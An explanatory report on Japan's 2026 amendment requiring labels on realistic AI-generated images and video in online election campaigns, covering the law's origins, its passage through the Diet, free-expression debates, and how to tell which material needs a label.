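# Japan's requirement to label AI-made images and video in election campaigns

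## What Japan decided and the election rules it builds on

On 13 July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the country's election law to require labels on realistic AI-made images and video in online campaigns. Under the new Article 142-5 of the Public Offices Election Act, anyone who distributes such material online to get a candidate elected must make sure the viewer's screen shows that AI was used. The same rule covers material meant to defeat a candidate if it is distributed between the official announcement of the election and polling day. The duty applies to private individuals as well as candidates and parties. It does not cover trivial edits or anything unlikely to pass for real footage, such as the illustrations and animation mentioned in the internal affairs ministry's *Summary of the Amending Act*. The requirement applies to elections announced on or after 1 March 2027. Leaving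 off the label carries no penalty of its own.

Japan's upper house completed the law on 13 July, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation*. Reports abroad often gave the impression that the news broke on 14 July, when Yoshimasa Hayashi, then internal affairs minister, spoke about the law at a press conference that had no legal effect. Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey and The Star in Malaysia both opened with his remarks, under the shared headline *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026). Both also described the rules as forbidding internet users and platforms from spreading false information about candidates. This is wrong about platforms, which must take measures to reduce harm to elections but are not banned from carrying falsehoods.

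The law is Act No. 58 of 2026, promulgated on 17 July, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Ordinary Voters Can Now Campaign by Email* (2026). It amends two statutes, the Public Offices Election Act and the Platform Act, which deals with harmful information online. Both already had a substantial effect on what people may post during a campaign.

### How the Public Offices Election Act controls campaigning

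The Public Offices Election Act dates from 1950 and covers elections to both houses of the Diet, to local assemblies, and for governors and mayors. Article 142 limits the distribution of "documents and drawings" for election campaigning, and later articles list exceptions. Anyone who distributes material beyond what the Act permits risks up to two years' imprisonment or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The Platform Act Guidelines Council's *Handbook on the Special Rules for Candidates for Public Office* (2025) explains to service providers that "documents and drawings" includes words and pictures on a computer or phone display.

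The rules on campaign posters show how detailed the control can be. *On the Act Partially Amending the Public Offices Election Act*, from the Tokyo ward of Shinagawa, describes changes promulgated in April 2025. Under these changes, a poster on an official board must show the candidate's name where voters can easily read it, and must not damage anyone else's reputation or offend public decency. Anyone who uses one to advertise a product faces a fine of up to one million yen.

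The Act also bars anyone from asking for votes on a candidate's behalf until the authorities have officially announced the election, on its notification day, and the candidate has registered. Campaigning must stop the day before the vote. Material that went online before that deadline may stay up on polling day, but nobody may send out more. People under 18 may not campaign, and adults may not use them to campaign. The Tokyo District Court has held this ban unconstitutional, but the 2026 amendment left it in place.

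These rules depend on what counts as election campaigning, a much narrower category than political speech. Courts and most commentators take it to mean activity that aims to elect a particular candidate in a particular election and that is directly or indirectly necessary and advantageous for winning votes. In proportional contests, a party's list can take the candidate's place. A video urging people to vote for one candidate for governor meets this test, but a general argument about consumption tax does not.

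Activity that seeks only a candidate's defeat, without promoting anyone else, falls outside the definition of election campaigning. The Act covers this negative campaigning in separate articles. However, an attack on one candidate may well count as election campaigning if it is an indirect way of winning votes for another. Election campaigning ends the day before the vote, while the online disclosure duties for negative campaigning run from notification day through polling day.

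### The 2013 reform and the Platform Act

Japan did not allow online campaigning until Act No. 10 of 2013 took effect on 26 May of that year. The act lets anyone, including ordinary voters, distribute campaign material through websites, including blogs, bulletin boards and social media. Only parties and candidates may campaign by email. Private individuals may not buy online advertisements that name a candidate or party, although parties may pay for advertisements that link to their own campaign pages.

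The reform also required anyone who distributes campaign material on the web to make sure that the recipient's screen correctly shows an email address or another means of reaching the distributor online, such as a social media account name. A parallel duty covers negative campaigning. Thirteen years later, the Diet extended this kind of disclosure to AI. The internal affairs ministry's *Comparative Table of Old and New Provisions* shows that the labelling duty reuses the earlier wording almost word for word, again requiring the distributor to make sure that the information appears correctly on the screen of the recipient's device.

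A missing contact address has consequences under the Platform Act. The act began in 2001 as a law that limited online services' liability for what their users post and gave people harmed by a post a way to find out who wrote it. It took its present name in April 2025. It now also requires designated platforms, the large services that the internal affairs minister names, to handle removal requests faster and publish yearly figures on how they handle them.

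The Platform Act has long contained a special defamation rule for candidates. Normally, a service that receives a complaint can ask the author whether to take the post down, and can remove it without owing the author damages if seven days pass with no objection. When a candidate complains about defamatory campaign material, the wait is two days. If the post also lacks the required contact address, the service may remove it without asking the author, but is not required to remove it.

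### What the 2026 amendment contains

The labelling duty is one item in a package, and the rest of the package matters to anyone running a campaign.

| Part | Where it stands | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling duty | Public Offices Election Act, new Article 142-5 | Requires an on-screen notice for realistic images and video made or altered with AI |
| Duty of internet users | Public Offices Election Act, Article 142-7, new first paragraph | Forbids harming the fairness of an election with falsehoods or distorted facts about a candidate |
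| Campaign email | Public Offices Election Act, Articles 142-3 and 142-4 | Ends the special rules, so that ordinary voters may campaign by email |
| Platform duties | Platform Act, Articles 27-2 and 28 | Requires designated platforms to reduce harm to fair elections and report on it yearly |
| Promised reviews | Supplementary Article 8 | Covers internet voting from overseas and the obstruction of campaign speeches |

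The labelling duty is now in Article 142-5, which used to contain the contact-address duty for negative campaigning. The contact-address duty has moved to Article 142-4, but older guidance, including the 2025 handbook, still cites it as Article 142-5.

Article 142-7 previously required people who use the internet in connection with an election to "endeavour" to use it properly and not to abuse free expression, for example by maliciously attacking a candidate. That sentence is now the second paragraph. Under the new first paragraph, the same people must not harm the fairness of an election by publishing falsehoods about a candidate or by distorting facts. It still carries no penalty, although an older offence in Article 235 covers some false statements intended to stop a person from being elected.

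The user duty in Article 142-7 applies whether or not AI is involved, and it covers different content from the labelling duty. If a campaign makes a lifelike AI video of a candidate reading their own manifesto, the video needs a label even if every word is accurate. A false rumour about a candidate's criminal record, typed by hand, needs no label but can breach Article 142-7.

The new paragraph protects "candidates", and a person becomes a candidate only on registering. A lie posted a month earlier may still be online when the campaign opens. Hiroyuki Konishi, an opposition member of the upper house, raised this in committee on 6 November 2026. The ministry replied that people should refrain from such posts before the campaign, that deleting them once the person stands is "desirable", and that it understood there to be a legal responsibility. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Special Act on the Dates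 of the Unified Local Elections Enacted* (2026) reports this exchange from a summary by Konishi's party, because the official minutes were not yet out. "Desirable" and "legal responsibility" are hard to reconcile, and the answer leaves unclear whether someone who simply leaves an old falsehood online has broken the law. A cautious campaign would review its old posts before notification day.

The email change is the part most voters are likely to notice. Under the 2013 rules, a voter could post an appeal for a candidate on social media quite freely, but committed an offence by emailing the same appeal to friends. Parties and candidates could email only people who had asked for or agreed to receive campaign messages, or existing subscribers to their political mail who had not objected. They had to keep records of this, respect refusals, and mark each message as campaign email with the sender's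 name. When the 2013 reform was written, its drafters expected email to be opened to everyone after a couple of national elections, but the change took thirteen years.

The amendment removes the special rules for email and treats it like any other way of distributing material over the internet. The contact-address duty and the general limits on age and timing remain. Because the labelling duty applies to all internet distribution, an AI-made picture in a campaign email needs a label just as it would on a social media page. Article 142-5 does not cover printed leaflets.

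Under the old email rules, someone who sent a campaign email without marking it as one risked up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The amendment abolishes that labelling duty and deletes the offence, along with the others specific to email. The ministry's comparison of the old and new texts shows no new offence in their place, so the new label for AI-made images and video has no penalty behind it.

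The promised review of internet voting from overseas should take place within about a year of promulgation, by around July 2027. It will cover how to confirm a voter's identity and how to present candidates on screen. The review of how to deal with people who obstruct campaign speeches has no deadline and must take account of the freedom of political activity. Neither review concerns AI labels. The National Governors' Association, which had lobbied for new rules on social media, thanked the Diet on the day of enactment in *On the Enactment of the Act Partially Amending the Public Offices Election Act*. It also asked the government to consider further measures in light of how the amendment works in practice, which the amendment does not require.

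### When the rules start to apply

The amendment takes effect on 1 March 2027, with what Jiji Press called "some exceptions". These matter little to campaigners because, according to the internal affairs ministry's *Outline of the Amending Act*, only the review clauses and some of the transitional provisions took effect on promulgation.

An election's notification day determines whether the old or new election rules apply, regardless of when a post is made or the vote is held. If a city announces a mayoral election on 28 February 2027 and votes on 7 March, the old rules govern that election to the end. A supporter who posts an unlabelled AI video on 3 March breaches no labelling duty, but a voter who emails friends that day to ask for their votes still commits an offence under the old rules. If an election for governor is announced on 25 March, the new rules apply from the first day of the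 campaign, so such a video needs a label and the voter may send the email. Neighbouring towns could campaign under different rules for a few days in early March.

The transition rule covers only the Public Offices Election Act, so designated platforms come under their new duty on 1 March even if an election is already in progress.

The first large test comes with the unified local elections on 11 and 25 April 2027. Japan holds these every four years so that local contests share common dates, and the Diet set the 2027 dates on 11 November 2026. About 1,000 elections will take place, including votes for governor in Hokkaido, Kanagawa and Osaka, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan's 2027 Unified Local Elections Set for April 11, 25* (2026). The table below shows the notification days set by law, as given by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, and its last column counts the days from notification to the eve of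 the vote.

| Election | Notification day | Polling day | Days of campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectural governors | 25 March | 11 April | 17 |
| Mayors of designated major cities | 28 March | 11 April | 14 |
| Assemblies of prefectures and designated major cities | 2 April | 11 April | 9 |
| Mayors and assemblies of other cities and Tokyo's special wards | 18 April | 25 April | 7 |
| Mayors and assemblies of towns and villages | 20 April | 25 April | 5 |

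The new rules cover all of these elections. But the campaigns are short, lasting only five days in towns and villages, so a misleading video could go unchallenged for the whole campaign.

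## How parliament came to require labels

The labelling duty came out of two years of complaints about social media in elections. In 2024 the complaints were about clipped videos, rumours and people shouting down speeches. Realistic AI video became a common complaint only with the general election of February 2026, five months before the Diet passed the law.

### The elections of 2024

*Changing Television Election Coverage*, by Yoshihiro Sasada, reviews the 2024 elections that raised awkward questions for Japan's established media. In one of them, a by-election for Tokyo's 15th district, members of the political group Tsubasa no To drowned out rival candidates' street speeches and chased their campaign vehicles. Many news organisations reported this only after the vote because they worried about treating the candidates unequally during the campaign.

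The press expected the election for governor of Tokyo to be a contest between the incumbent, Yuriko Koike, and the opposition politician Renho. Koike won, but Shinji Ishimaru, who had spread clips of his street speeches on social media and video sites, came second with 1,658,363 votes to Renho's 1,283,262.

The November 2024 race for governor of Hyogo did the most to make social media an election issue. The prefectural assembly had passed a vote of no confidence in the governor, Motohiko Saito, after an official accused him of harassing staff. Saito lost his post, stood again and won. Much of the online argument was about whether the accusations were true. Takashi Tachibana, who led a small party hostile to the public broadcaster NHK, also entered the race and used his own campaign to support Saito. The Japanese press calls this "two-horsepower" campaigning, because one candidate benefits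 from two candidates' campaigning rights. In NHK's exit poll, voters most often named social media and video sites as what they had relied on most in deciding how to vote.

That poll shows where voters got their information, but not how much of it was false or whether it changed anyone's vote. People who already favoured Saito may have spent more time on sites that favoured him. In any case, the complaints about Hyogo concerned ordinary posts and videos, so a rule about AI labels would have made little difference there.

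The Diet's first response was modest. It passed the poster reform in the spring of 2025, and the parties' joint council on election campaigning issued a message about social media and "two-horsepower" candidates, who run to help another candidate win. People who wanted stronger rules were not satisfied. After the upper house election of July 2025, the *Emergency Proposal on Securing Open and Fair Elections* criticized smears, unverified claims and extreme posts made to earn money from views, and urged the government and the Diet to act soon. It started from the guarantee of free expression. The National Governors' Association set up a study group that October and began lobbying after the group reported in April 2026, according to the association's statement on enactment.

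### The alleged smear videos

In the spring of 2026 the weekly magazine *Shukan Bunshun* accused Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's team of making and spreading videos to defame her opponents. According to the magazine, the targets included Shinjiro Koizumi, her rival in the 2025 leadership race of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and opposition politicians in the general election of February 2026. Takaichi denied the accusation in parliament on 8 May, saying her staff had told her that they had shared no negative information or video about other candidates (Jiji Press, *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals*, 2026).

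Reports abroad treated this as a story about AI. The AFP article in The Star said the new law followed allegations that people had used AI-generated content to smear candidates in both contests. These were still allegations in July, when the bill was before its last committee, where Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house, said the affair could not be overlooked and called for a full investigation. It is unclear how many people saw the videos.

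Even if the best-known allegation behind the law is entirely true and the videos were realistic AI fakes, the labelling duty would have covered only some of them at most. It would not have covered the videos aimed at Koizumi, because a party leadership race is not an election under the Public Offices Election Act. It could have covered those from the general election if they attacked candidates after notification day.

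### The general election of February 2026

Takaichi dissolved the lower house on 23 January 2026, and Japan voted 16 days later, on 8 February, the shortest such interval since the Second World War. Just before the election, lower house members of two opposition parties had formed the Centrist Reform Alliance, which became the LDP's main opponent. The LDP won 316 of the 465 seats, while the Alliance fell from 167 to 49.

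The clearest evidence of a change in the use of AI is a count by the Japan Fact-check Center, which its editor-in-chief, Daisuke Furuta, reported in the June 2026 issue of *Voters*, the magazine of the Association for Promoting Fair Elections. The center counted 96 articles by fact-checkers, newspapers and broadcasters that checked false or misleading claims during the campaign. Sixteen of them dealt with material suspected of being AI-made, up from one in the upper house election seven months earlier.

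Some of this material attacked parties and candidates, and some was flattering, such as footage of elderly people wildly cheering the prime minister. Other fakes showed the Centrists breaking into dance. Furuta says the quality is far higher than in earlier years, when a blurred jawline or an odd mouth movement gave a fake away, and that people can no longer tell such videos from real ones.

The rise from one article to sixteen is striking, but the counts depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and several articles could concern the same video. Furuta also calls these cases "suspected" AI fakes, so the count is not limited to proven ones. It does not measure how many people watched them.

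People posted about 90,000 election-related videos on YouTube during the campaign, which drew roughly 2.8 billion views, ten times the figure for the 2024 general election. Financial News' *YouTube Shorts Shook Up Japan's Election* (2026) cites these numbers from the *Asahi Shimbun*. They cover honest videos as well as false ones, and nobody has worked out what share AI produced.

Money is probably one reason so many AI-made clips appeared. YouTube and TikTok pay accounts that attract many views, and generative AI makes convincing clips cheap to produce, The Japan Times reported the day before the vote in *In Japan, generative AI takes fake election news to new levels* (2026). In the article, a professor at the International University of Japan suggested that platforms consider suspending payments to users who spread sensational information, particularly during elections. The parties took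 up that idea in May.

There is also a survey of what voters believed. Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University questioned people online from the night of the election until 10 February and received 1,793 valid responses. He asked about five claims that had been confirmed as false. About half of the respondents, 921 people, had seen or heard at least one of them, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). The breakdown in *Voters* is more telling:

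| False claim | Share who had met it | Share of those who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners buying to speculate are the cause of rising apartment prices | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Abolishing the Children and Families Agency would pay for tax cuts | 15.6% | 72.8% |
| Video of the crowd at a Centrist street speech was AI-made | 11.8% | 67.0% |
| The Centrists' co-leader said there are things more important than human beings | 10.7% | 72.9% |
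| A photograph of the crowd at a Takaichi speech really showed a New Year countdown in Shibuya | 5.9% | 65.1% |

Respondents encountered these claims 1,585 times and believed them 1,267 times, or about 80%. The most widespread by far was a claim about house prices that anyone could type in a sentence. Both claims about pictures misidentified genuine images as something else, and one was a false allegation of AI use. A duty to label AI video does not stop anyone from wrongly calling a real video AI-made. It might even help them a little, if voters come to expect labels and argue about whether one is missing.

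The labelling duty may still be useful. Ogasawara picked five claims, and a survey built around the fakes in Furuta's count could have had quite different results. But the evidence from February gives much more reason to worry about false information in general than about AI in particular, which may be why the label became one part of a larger bill.

### How the duty moved from platforms to users

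The parties wrote the bill themselves, in the same cross-party council that had issued the 2025 message. On 14 May 2026, nine of them, including the LDP and the Centrist Reform Alliance, agreed on its main points. *Japan to oblige social media operators to combat fake info* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) includes a photograph of the LDP's Ichiro Aisawa speaking at the meeting. The parties wanted platforms to limit the harm from false information and slander, for instance by halting payments to users and responding better to removal requests. Platforms would also have to assess how far they had carried out these measures and disclose the results.

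Jiji Press' *Japan to Oblige Social Media Operators to Combat Fake Info* reported that the legislation, as planned at this point, would require social media operators, too, to label AI-generated content on their services. The parties asked the lower house's Legislative Bureau to start drafting it.

They met again on 27 May and agreed that campaign images and videos should carry a label if people might mistake them for real footage. Anything clearly AI-made would be exempt. They had not yet decided whether to punish offenders, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections*. They were also considering measures against people who disrupt campaigns by shouting, as had happened in the Tokyo by-election two years earlier.

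By the time of the June outline, the duty to label fell on users. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Responsibility of Social Media Users during Elections* (2026), published on 13 June, describes a requirement that users attach "warning labels" when they post realistic images or videos made with generative AI. The outline also included the ban on falsehoods, the platforms' duty to take "necessary measures" and the starting date.

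| Stage | Who has to label | What needs a label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 14 May | Platform operators | AI-generated content |
| Agreement of 27 May | Not stated in Jiji Press' report | AI-made campaign images and videos that could pass for real |
| Outline reported on 13 June | Users who post | Images and videos made with generative AI that could pass for real |
| Law enacted on 13 July | Anyone distributing campaign or negative campaign material online | Images and videos made or altered with AI, apart from trivial edits and anything that would not pass for real |

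Putting the duty on users makes some sense, because someone who makes a video knows how they made it, while a platform has to work that out from the file. But the people most determined to deceive voters are the least likely to add a label, and many people who distribute a false video didn't make it. In an internal affairs ministry survey that *Voters* reproduces, 25.5% of people who had come across false claims had passed them on in some way. The most common reason, given by 27.1%, was that the information was surprising.

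In May, the parties had meant to require platforms by law to detect AI-generated content and inform users of it. In June, the lower house committee instead attached a resolution to the bill demanding that the internal affairs minister issue guidelines with examples of what platforms should do, including these two tasks.

Several other things changed before the final text. The June outline covered material "created" with generative AI, whereas the bill that the parties submitted also covered material modified with AI. This matters because a real photograph with one altered face can mislead as badly as an invented one. The wider wording needed an exception for trivial changes, which appears in the ministry's summary of the law. The final text also drops the word "generative" and refers to AI-related technology in general. Some of these differences may be smaller than they look, since a short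 news report of an outline is bound to simplify it.

The wording of the platforms' task also changed. The outline required them to reduce the effects of information that broke the law, contained falsehoods or distorted facts. The enacted version refers to information liable to harm the fairness of elections, and lets the measures vary with the nature of each service. The shouting down of speeches in 2024 had helped start the debate, but the parties left that problem to the later review.

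### The votes

The parties submitted the bill on 24 June, as The Mainichi's *Japan parties submit bill to regulate social media in elections* (2026) reported. The lower house's Special Committee on Political Reform approved it unanimously the next day. The committee could act this quickly because the parties had negotiated in the council beforehand, but outsiders had little time to examine the text. Jiji Press already expected the Diet to pass the bill before the session ended, according to its report *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use*.

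The full lower house passed the bill on 26 June. The committee had approved it unanimously, but this vote was by a majority, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections*. *Japan set to adopt social media election rules* (Sakamaki, 2026) gave 17 July as the session's closing date, which left the upper house three weeks.

The upper house's special committee on political reform approved the bill on 10 July, again by a majority, with the Communists voting in favour. The full house passed it into law on 13 July, 19 days after the parties had submitted it.

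The size of the opposition is unclear because neither Jiji Press nor *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave a count for any of the divided votes or named the members who voted against the bill. The difference between the votes in the lower house committee and the full house may mean that the opponents belonged to small groups without a seat on the committee, but this is a guess. Their reasons are also unclear, and they may have objected to other parts of the package rather than to AI labels.

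### Free expression and the lack of a penalty

The best-documented criticism of the bill came from the Japanese Communist Party, which voted for it. The party's newspaper, *Akahata*, covered both committee debates in *Bill to Regulate Social Media in Elections Approved* (2026) and *Toward Regulation of Social Media in Elections* (2026). It gave most of the space to the party's own members and reported the sponsors' answers only briefly. Eikei Suzuki of the LDP gave those answers in both houses.

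The Communists agreed that parliament should act. Yamazoe, speaking in favour of the bill in the upper house committee, said that false and mistaken information was threatening the fairness of elections. But he said the root of the problem was the Public Offices Election Act itself, and called its limits on campaigning unjustly strict. His colleague Tetsuya Shiokawa had made the same argument in the lower house, saying that a false claim can stay online unanswered through a whole campaign while the Act restricts how a candidate can answer it in person.

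A candidate targeted by a fake video cannot legally go door to door to deny it, because the Act bans canvassing at people's homes, and the limits on printed material prevent mass leafleting. Shiokawa wanted to abolish the canvassing ban and rethink the limits on printed material. He also proposed loosening the rules on debates organised through the media, reconsidering the length of campaigns, and bringing back joint speech meetings, where rival candidates address the same audience. Both men argued that voters needed more good information as well as less bad information. Suzuki replied to Shiokawa that the sponsors wished to go on discussing these matters, but he did not commit them to any changes.

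Shiokawa also questioned the new ban on falsehoods in Article 142-7, asking whether it would not discourage voters from campaigning, even without a penalty. He said the Diet should widen the freedom to campaign so that elections would not be open only to a special few. *Akahata* records no direct reply from Suzuki to this question.

People sometimes extend this objection to the labelling duty, where it is weaker. A voter who made a video only has to know whether they used AI and whether the result looks real, whereas the ban on falsehoods requires them to judge whether a claim is true and whether it distorts the facts, which honest people often get wrong. Once they have labelled the video, this duty doesn't stop them from publishing it. The duty may still have some chilling effect. Someone who touched up a photograph with an AI tool may decide not to post it because they don't know whether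 the change counts as trivial, and someone who can't tell where another person's clip came from may decide not to share it.

Shiokawa also objected to the executive writing the guidelines on what platforms must do. Because the guidelines would touch on the content of election campaigns, he thought this was a problem for parliamentary democracy. The worry is reasonable, since a minister normally belongs to a party with its own candidates. Suzuki answered that the cross-party council would discuss the guidelines and that the ministry would base them on what the parties agreed. This was probably the most substantial assurance the Communists got, though it depends on the parties continuing to work together.

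Yamazoe pressed the sponsors on whether the "necessary measures" for platforms included limits on the payments that users earn from views. He argued that limiting these payments would not restrict campaigning or political activity itself. This is a clever answer to the free-expression problem, because a platform could remove the incentive to post sensational fakes without removing any posts. Suzuki again referred the question to the council, saying the parties would discuss it for the guidelines.

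On 27 May the sponsors had not yet decided whether to penalize a missing label, but the bill they submitted created a duty to label with no punishment. Officials explained in general terms, according to The Star, that the new rules had to balance free speech against the integrity of elections. That fits the debate in committee, where even a ban with no penalty had drawn a complaint about chilling voters. A criminal penalty would have exposed ordinary supporters to prosecution over a picture they shared in a hurry, and Japan's election law already punishes many campaign activities.

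The same article reports a different explanation from the business daily *Nikkei*, which suggested that the Japanese government may have wanted to avoid the kind of friction that arose between the United States and the European Union when the EU fined platforms under its Digital Services Act. This could well explain why the law has no fines for platforms, many of which are American. It does not explain the lack of fines under the labelling duty, since fining a Japanese voter over an unlabelled video would cost an American company nothing. Concern about voters' freedom to campaign is a more convincing reason for that part of the law.

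## Deciding whether an image or video needs a label

Since nobody faces a penalty for leaving off a label, the labelling duty depends on people recognising when it applies to them. That is harder than it sounds, because Article 142-5 puts the whole test into one long sentence. Going by the wording in the internal affairs ministry's comparison of the old and new texts, it breaks down into six questions:

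1. Is it an image or a video?
2. Did someone use AI-related technology to make or alter it?
3. If AI only altered it, is the change more than minor by ordinary social standards?
4. Could anyone mistake the result for a real photograph or real footage?
5. Does it reach people's screens over the internet or a similar network?
6. Is it for election campaigning, or for negative campaigning between notification day and polling day?

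The material needs a label only if the answer to every question is yes. The third question does not apply when AI produced the whole picture.

There is little official guidance on these questions. The ministry's summary of the law gives only illustrations and animation as examples of exempt material. It only repeats the law's wording on minor changes, and it does not mention sound or reposts. *Akahata*'s account of the lower house committee debate on 25 June records no discussion of these points.

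The best substitute is the guideline on online campaigning that a council of the political parties published in April 2013, when Japan first allowed such campaigning. It explains several terms that Article 142-5 reuses, including what counts as distributing something online. The council did not have AI in mind, so applying these explanations to the labelling duty requires inference, and a court could disagree.

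### AI, minor changes and realistic results

The law takes its definition of AI from Act No. 53 of 2025, Japan's general law on promoting AI research and use. Article 2 of that act covers technology that artificially performs human functions of cognition, reasoning and judgement, and information systems that use it to turn input into output. This covers much more than image generators and probably includes a phone camera that recognises faces and sharpens them automatically, so people can't assume they are exempt because they never typed a prompt. Keeping most everyday photographs out of the rule therefore depends on the exception for minor changes.

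Fakes made without AI do not need a label, however convincing they are. These include photographs edited by hand to put a rival in a compromising scene, footage of a hired lookalike, old footage passed off as new, and speeches cut misleadingly with ordinary editing software, which were one of the main complaints in 2024. The ban on falsehoods in Article 142-7 may still apply to all of these.

The exception for minor changes covers only alterations, not images made entirely by AI. If a candidate illustrates a childcare policy online with an AI-made photograph of a smiling family, the article's wording requires a label because AI made the whole picture and it looks real, even though it probably misleads nobody about anything important. This may be the most common way that campaigns that have switched from stock photographs to AI-made ones come under the rule.

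Under the law, whether an alteration is minor depends on the content of the change, judged "in light of socially accepted ideas". This suggests that what the picture now shows matters more than how much of it changed. For example, erasing one word from a protester's placard is a tiny edit that could reverse the placard's meaning. Replacing a grey sky with a blue one changes half the picture but usually doesn't mislead voters about the candidate.

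Ordinary retouching gives some idea of what people already accept. Kansai TV's *"It's AI, the Photo Is Just an Image"* (2026) reports on a visit to Ono Planning Office, a firm that has worked on more than 1,000 elections. Its staff lighten skin tone and remove moles in real photographs, and use an AI tool to remove the reflection of fluorescent lights from a candidate's glasses. The firm limits AI to this kind of correction and wrote its own guidelines in November 2026. Its head said that generating a face is different because the result is a different person.

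Most people would probably call the firm's corrections minor, since photographers made similar ones long before AI. Edits that fall between removing a mole and inventing a face are harder to classify. Smoothing a 70-year-old candidate's skin until they look 45, for example, changes something that some voters care about. There is no official answer, and a careful campaign would label the picture or use a less flattering one.

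The exception for unrealistic material applies only where there is no risk that people will mistake it for something a camera recorded. If some viewers would be fooled, the material needs a label, even if most would spot the AI. Drawn styles are exempt, as the ministry's summary confirms. A lifelike picture of a candidate riding a dinosaur should be exempt too, because nobody would believe it. The February fakes of Centrist politicians breaking into dance are a harder case, but a similar video would probably need a label because politicians do sometimes dance in public.

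The law does not specify which kind of viewer to consider. Someone who makes AI videos every day will notice things that an occasional user misses on a small screen. Because the article refers to a risk of mistake, it makes sense to consider the less experienced viewer.

### Online distribution for a campaign

The amended Act defines the online method as sending something electronically so that it appears on the screen of the recipient's device, excluding broadcasts. The 2013 law had the same definition, which the parties' guideline interpreted broadly. It covers websites, social media, video sharing, live streams and any future services, and even an office network or an infrared link between two devices. The labelling duty therefore applies to an AI-made video on YouTube but not to the same video broadcast on television.

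According to the guideline, the requirement also covers messages between users of services such as Facebook and LINE, a Japanese messaging app. If a supporter sends a realistic AI picture of a candidate to a group chat, the picture is not exempt just because the chat is private.

The last question is whether the material is for election campaigning or negative campaigning. The 2013 guideline cites a 1930 ruling by what was then Japan's highest court for the distinction between the two. General commentary is neither, so a columnist who illustrates an article about fakes with an AI-made picture does not have to label it.

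This emphasis on purpose may leave a substantial gap. Many of the people who posted AI clips in February were probably after advertising money and may not have cared who won. Someone who invents footage of crowds cheering the prime minister to get views could argue that they are not trying to elect anybody. That argument is weak if the video tells people how to vote, since a court could infer the purpose from the content. It is stronger if the clip only flatters a politician, and the article does not address material that helps a candidate unintentionally.

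### Who has to add the label

Anyone who distributes realistic AI material must label it, including ordinary voters. This also applies to foreign nationals, because the 2013 guideline confirms that they may campaign online even though they can't vote. People who may not campaign at all, such as judges, police officers and anyone under 18, may not distribute campaign material even if they label it.

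A design firm that makes a video and hands it to a campaign has not distributed it, so the campaign is responsible for the label. The firm should still tell its client that it used AI, because the client may have no other way of knowing.

Candidates can't easily shift the responsibility to their staff. Under the old rules for campaign email, the guideline treated a secretary, relative or friend who sent email on a candidate's instructions as merely the candidate's "hands and feet". By the same reasoning, if an assistant posts an unlabelled AI picture to the candidate's official account on the candidate's orders, the candidate has distributed it.

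### Clear cases and open ones

Six common cases have fairly clear answers. The answer on cartoons comes directly from the ministry, and the other five follow from the wording of the article.

| Material posted online during a campaign | Label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's portrait, brightened | No | An ordinary brightness control may involve no AI, and the change is minor even if an AI tool made it |
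| A real photograph of a rally with extra supporters added by AI | Yes | The size of the crowd is the point of the picture, so the change is not minor |
| An AI-made cartoon of a candidate | No | Nobody would take it for a photograph |
| A realistic AI video of a rival confessing to a crime | Yes | It meets every condition, though a label does not make the false claim lawful |
| An AI imitation of a candidate's voice, with no picture | No | The article covers only images and video |
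| A campaign message written by AI | No | Text is not an image |

The most troubling omission is AI-made voices, which need no label. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe over the telephone could do as much damage as a fake video. If someone uploads the recording to a video site with a genuine portrait of the candidate on the screen, it still needs no label, because the image is not AI-made. If AI also made the portrait, and it looks real, the label has to cover the portrait but not the voice.

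#### Genuine footage with a cloned voice

Suppose someone takes real footage of a candidate's speech and replaces the words with new ones in an AI copy of the candidate's voice. If they also use AI to make the lips match, they have altered the picture and the video needs a label. If they change only the soundtrack, it is unclear from the text of the requirement whether the video needs one.

On a narrow reading, nobody has altered the "footage", because every frame is genuine. The Japanese word, *eizō*, refers primarily to moving pictures, and the notice required by the article is about the image or footage and doesn't mention sound. But people watch a video as a whole, and they would think this one was a recording of the candidate saying those words, which is the kind of mistake the article is meant to prevent.

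The narrow reading fits the requirement's wording better, although the wide one is closer to its purpose. Courts tend to read offences narrowly, but this duty carries no penalty, so there is less reason to do so here. Until the ministry or a court decides which reading applies, anyone who uses a cloned voice in a campaign video should label the video.

#### A voter's repost

It is also unclear what happens when a voter shares an unlabelled AI video that someone else made. The article applies to a person who distributes the material, with no exception for people who did not make it. The parties' 2013 guideline said that forwarding a campaign email is generally a new act of distribution. If that is right, a voter who downloads a video and uploads it to their own account has certainly distributed it.

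Pressing a repost button probably counts too, though this is less certain. It shows the video to the voter's followers, much as forwarding an email shows it to new readers. This seems to outweigh the fact that the original author can still delete the post and the voter can't edit it. The voter can add a comment saying the video is AI-made, or choose not to share it.

A harder case is a voter who shares an AI-made video without a label because they believe it is real. Article 142-5 makes no exception for ignorance, so read literally, this voter has breached the duty to label. That would be harsh if a breach carried a penalty, but it does not.

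People who share a post do not need to do anything more if its original label remains visible. If someone cuts off the label and uploads the video again, that person is responsible for the new version, and the original author probably is not. Similarly, under the 2013 guideline, senders are not responsible for messages that a recipient's own settings forward automatically.

#### An attack video posted the day before notification day

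The labelling duty for material that only attacks a candidate begins on notification day. If someone posts a realistic AI video the evening before, solely to stop a person from being elected, the video does not need a label at that time.

An attack video posted before the campaign period does need a label if it is meant to help a rival, because it then counts as election campaigning, for which Article 142-5 sets no dates. Even with a label, the video is illegal because campaigning has not yet begun. According to a 2013 leaflet on the city of Tochigi's website, the maximum penalty for campaigning early is a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. People who post attack videos early therefore have a strong reason to insist that they support nobody.

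Someone may post a purely negative video before the campaign opens and leave it online. Whether it needs a label once the campaign opens depends on the meaning of "distribute". The rule in Article 142-3 that lets campaign posts stay up on polling day treats distributing something and leaving it up as separate acts, which suggests that the old video needs no label. But the Diet evidently thought that people needed permission to leave material up, which suggests that doing so might otherwise count as campaigning. The first argument is slightly stronger, because the labelling duty depends on when the material is distributed.

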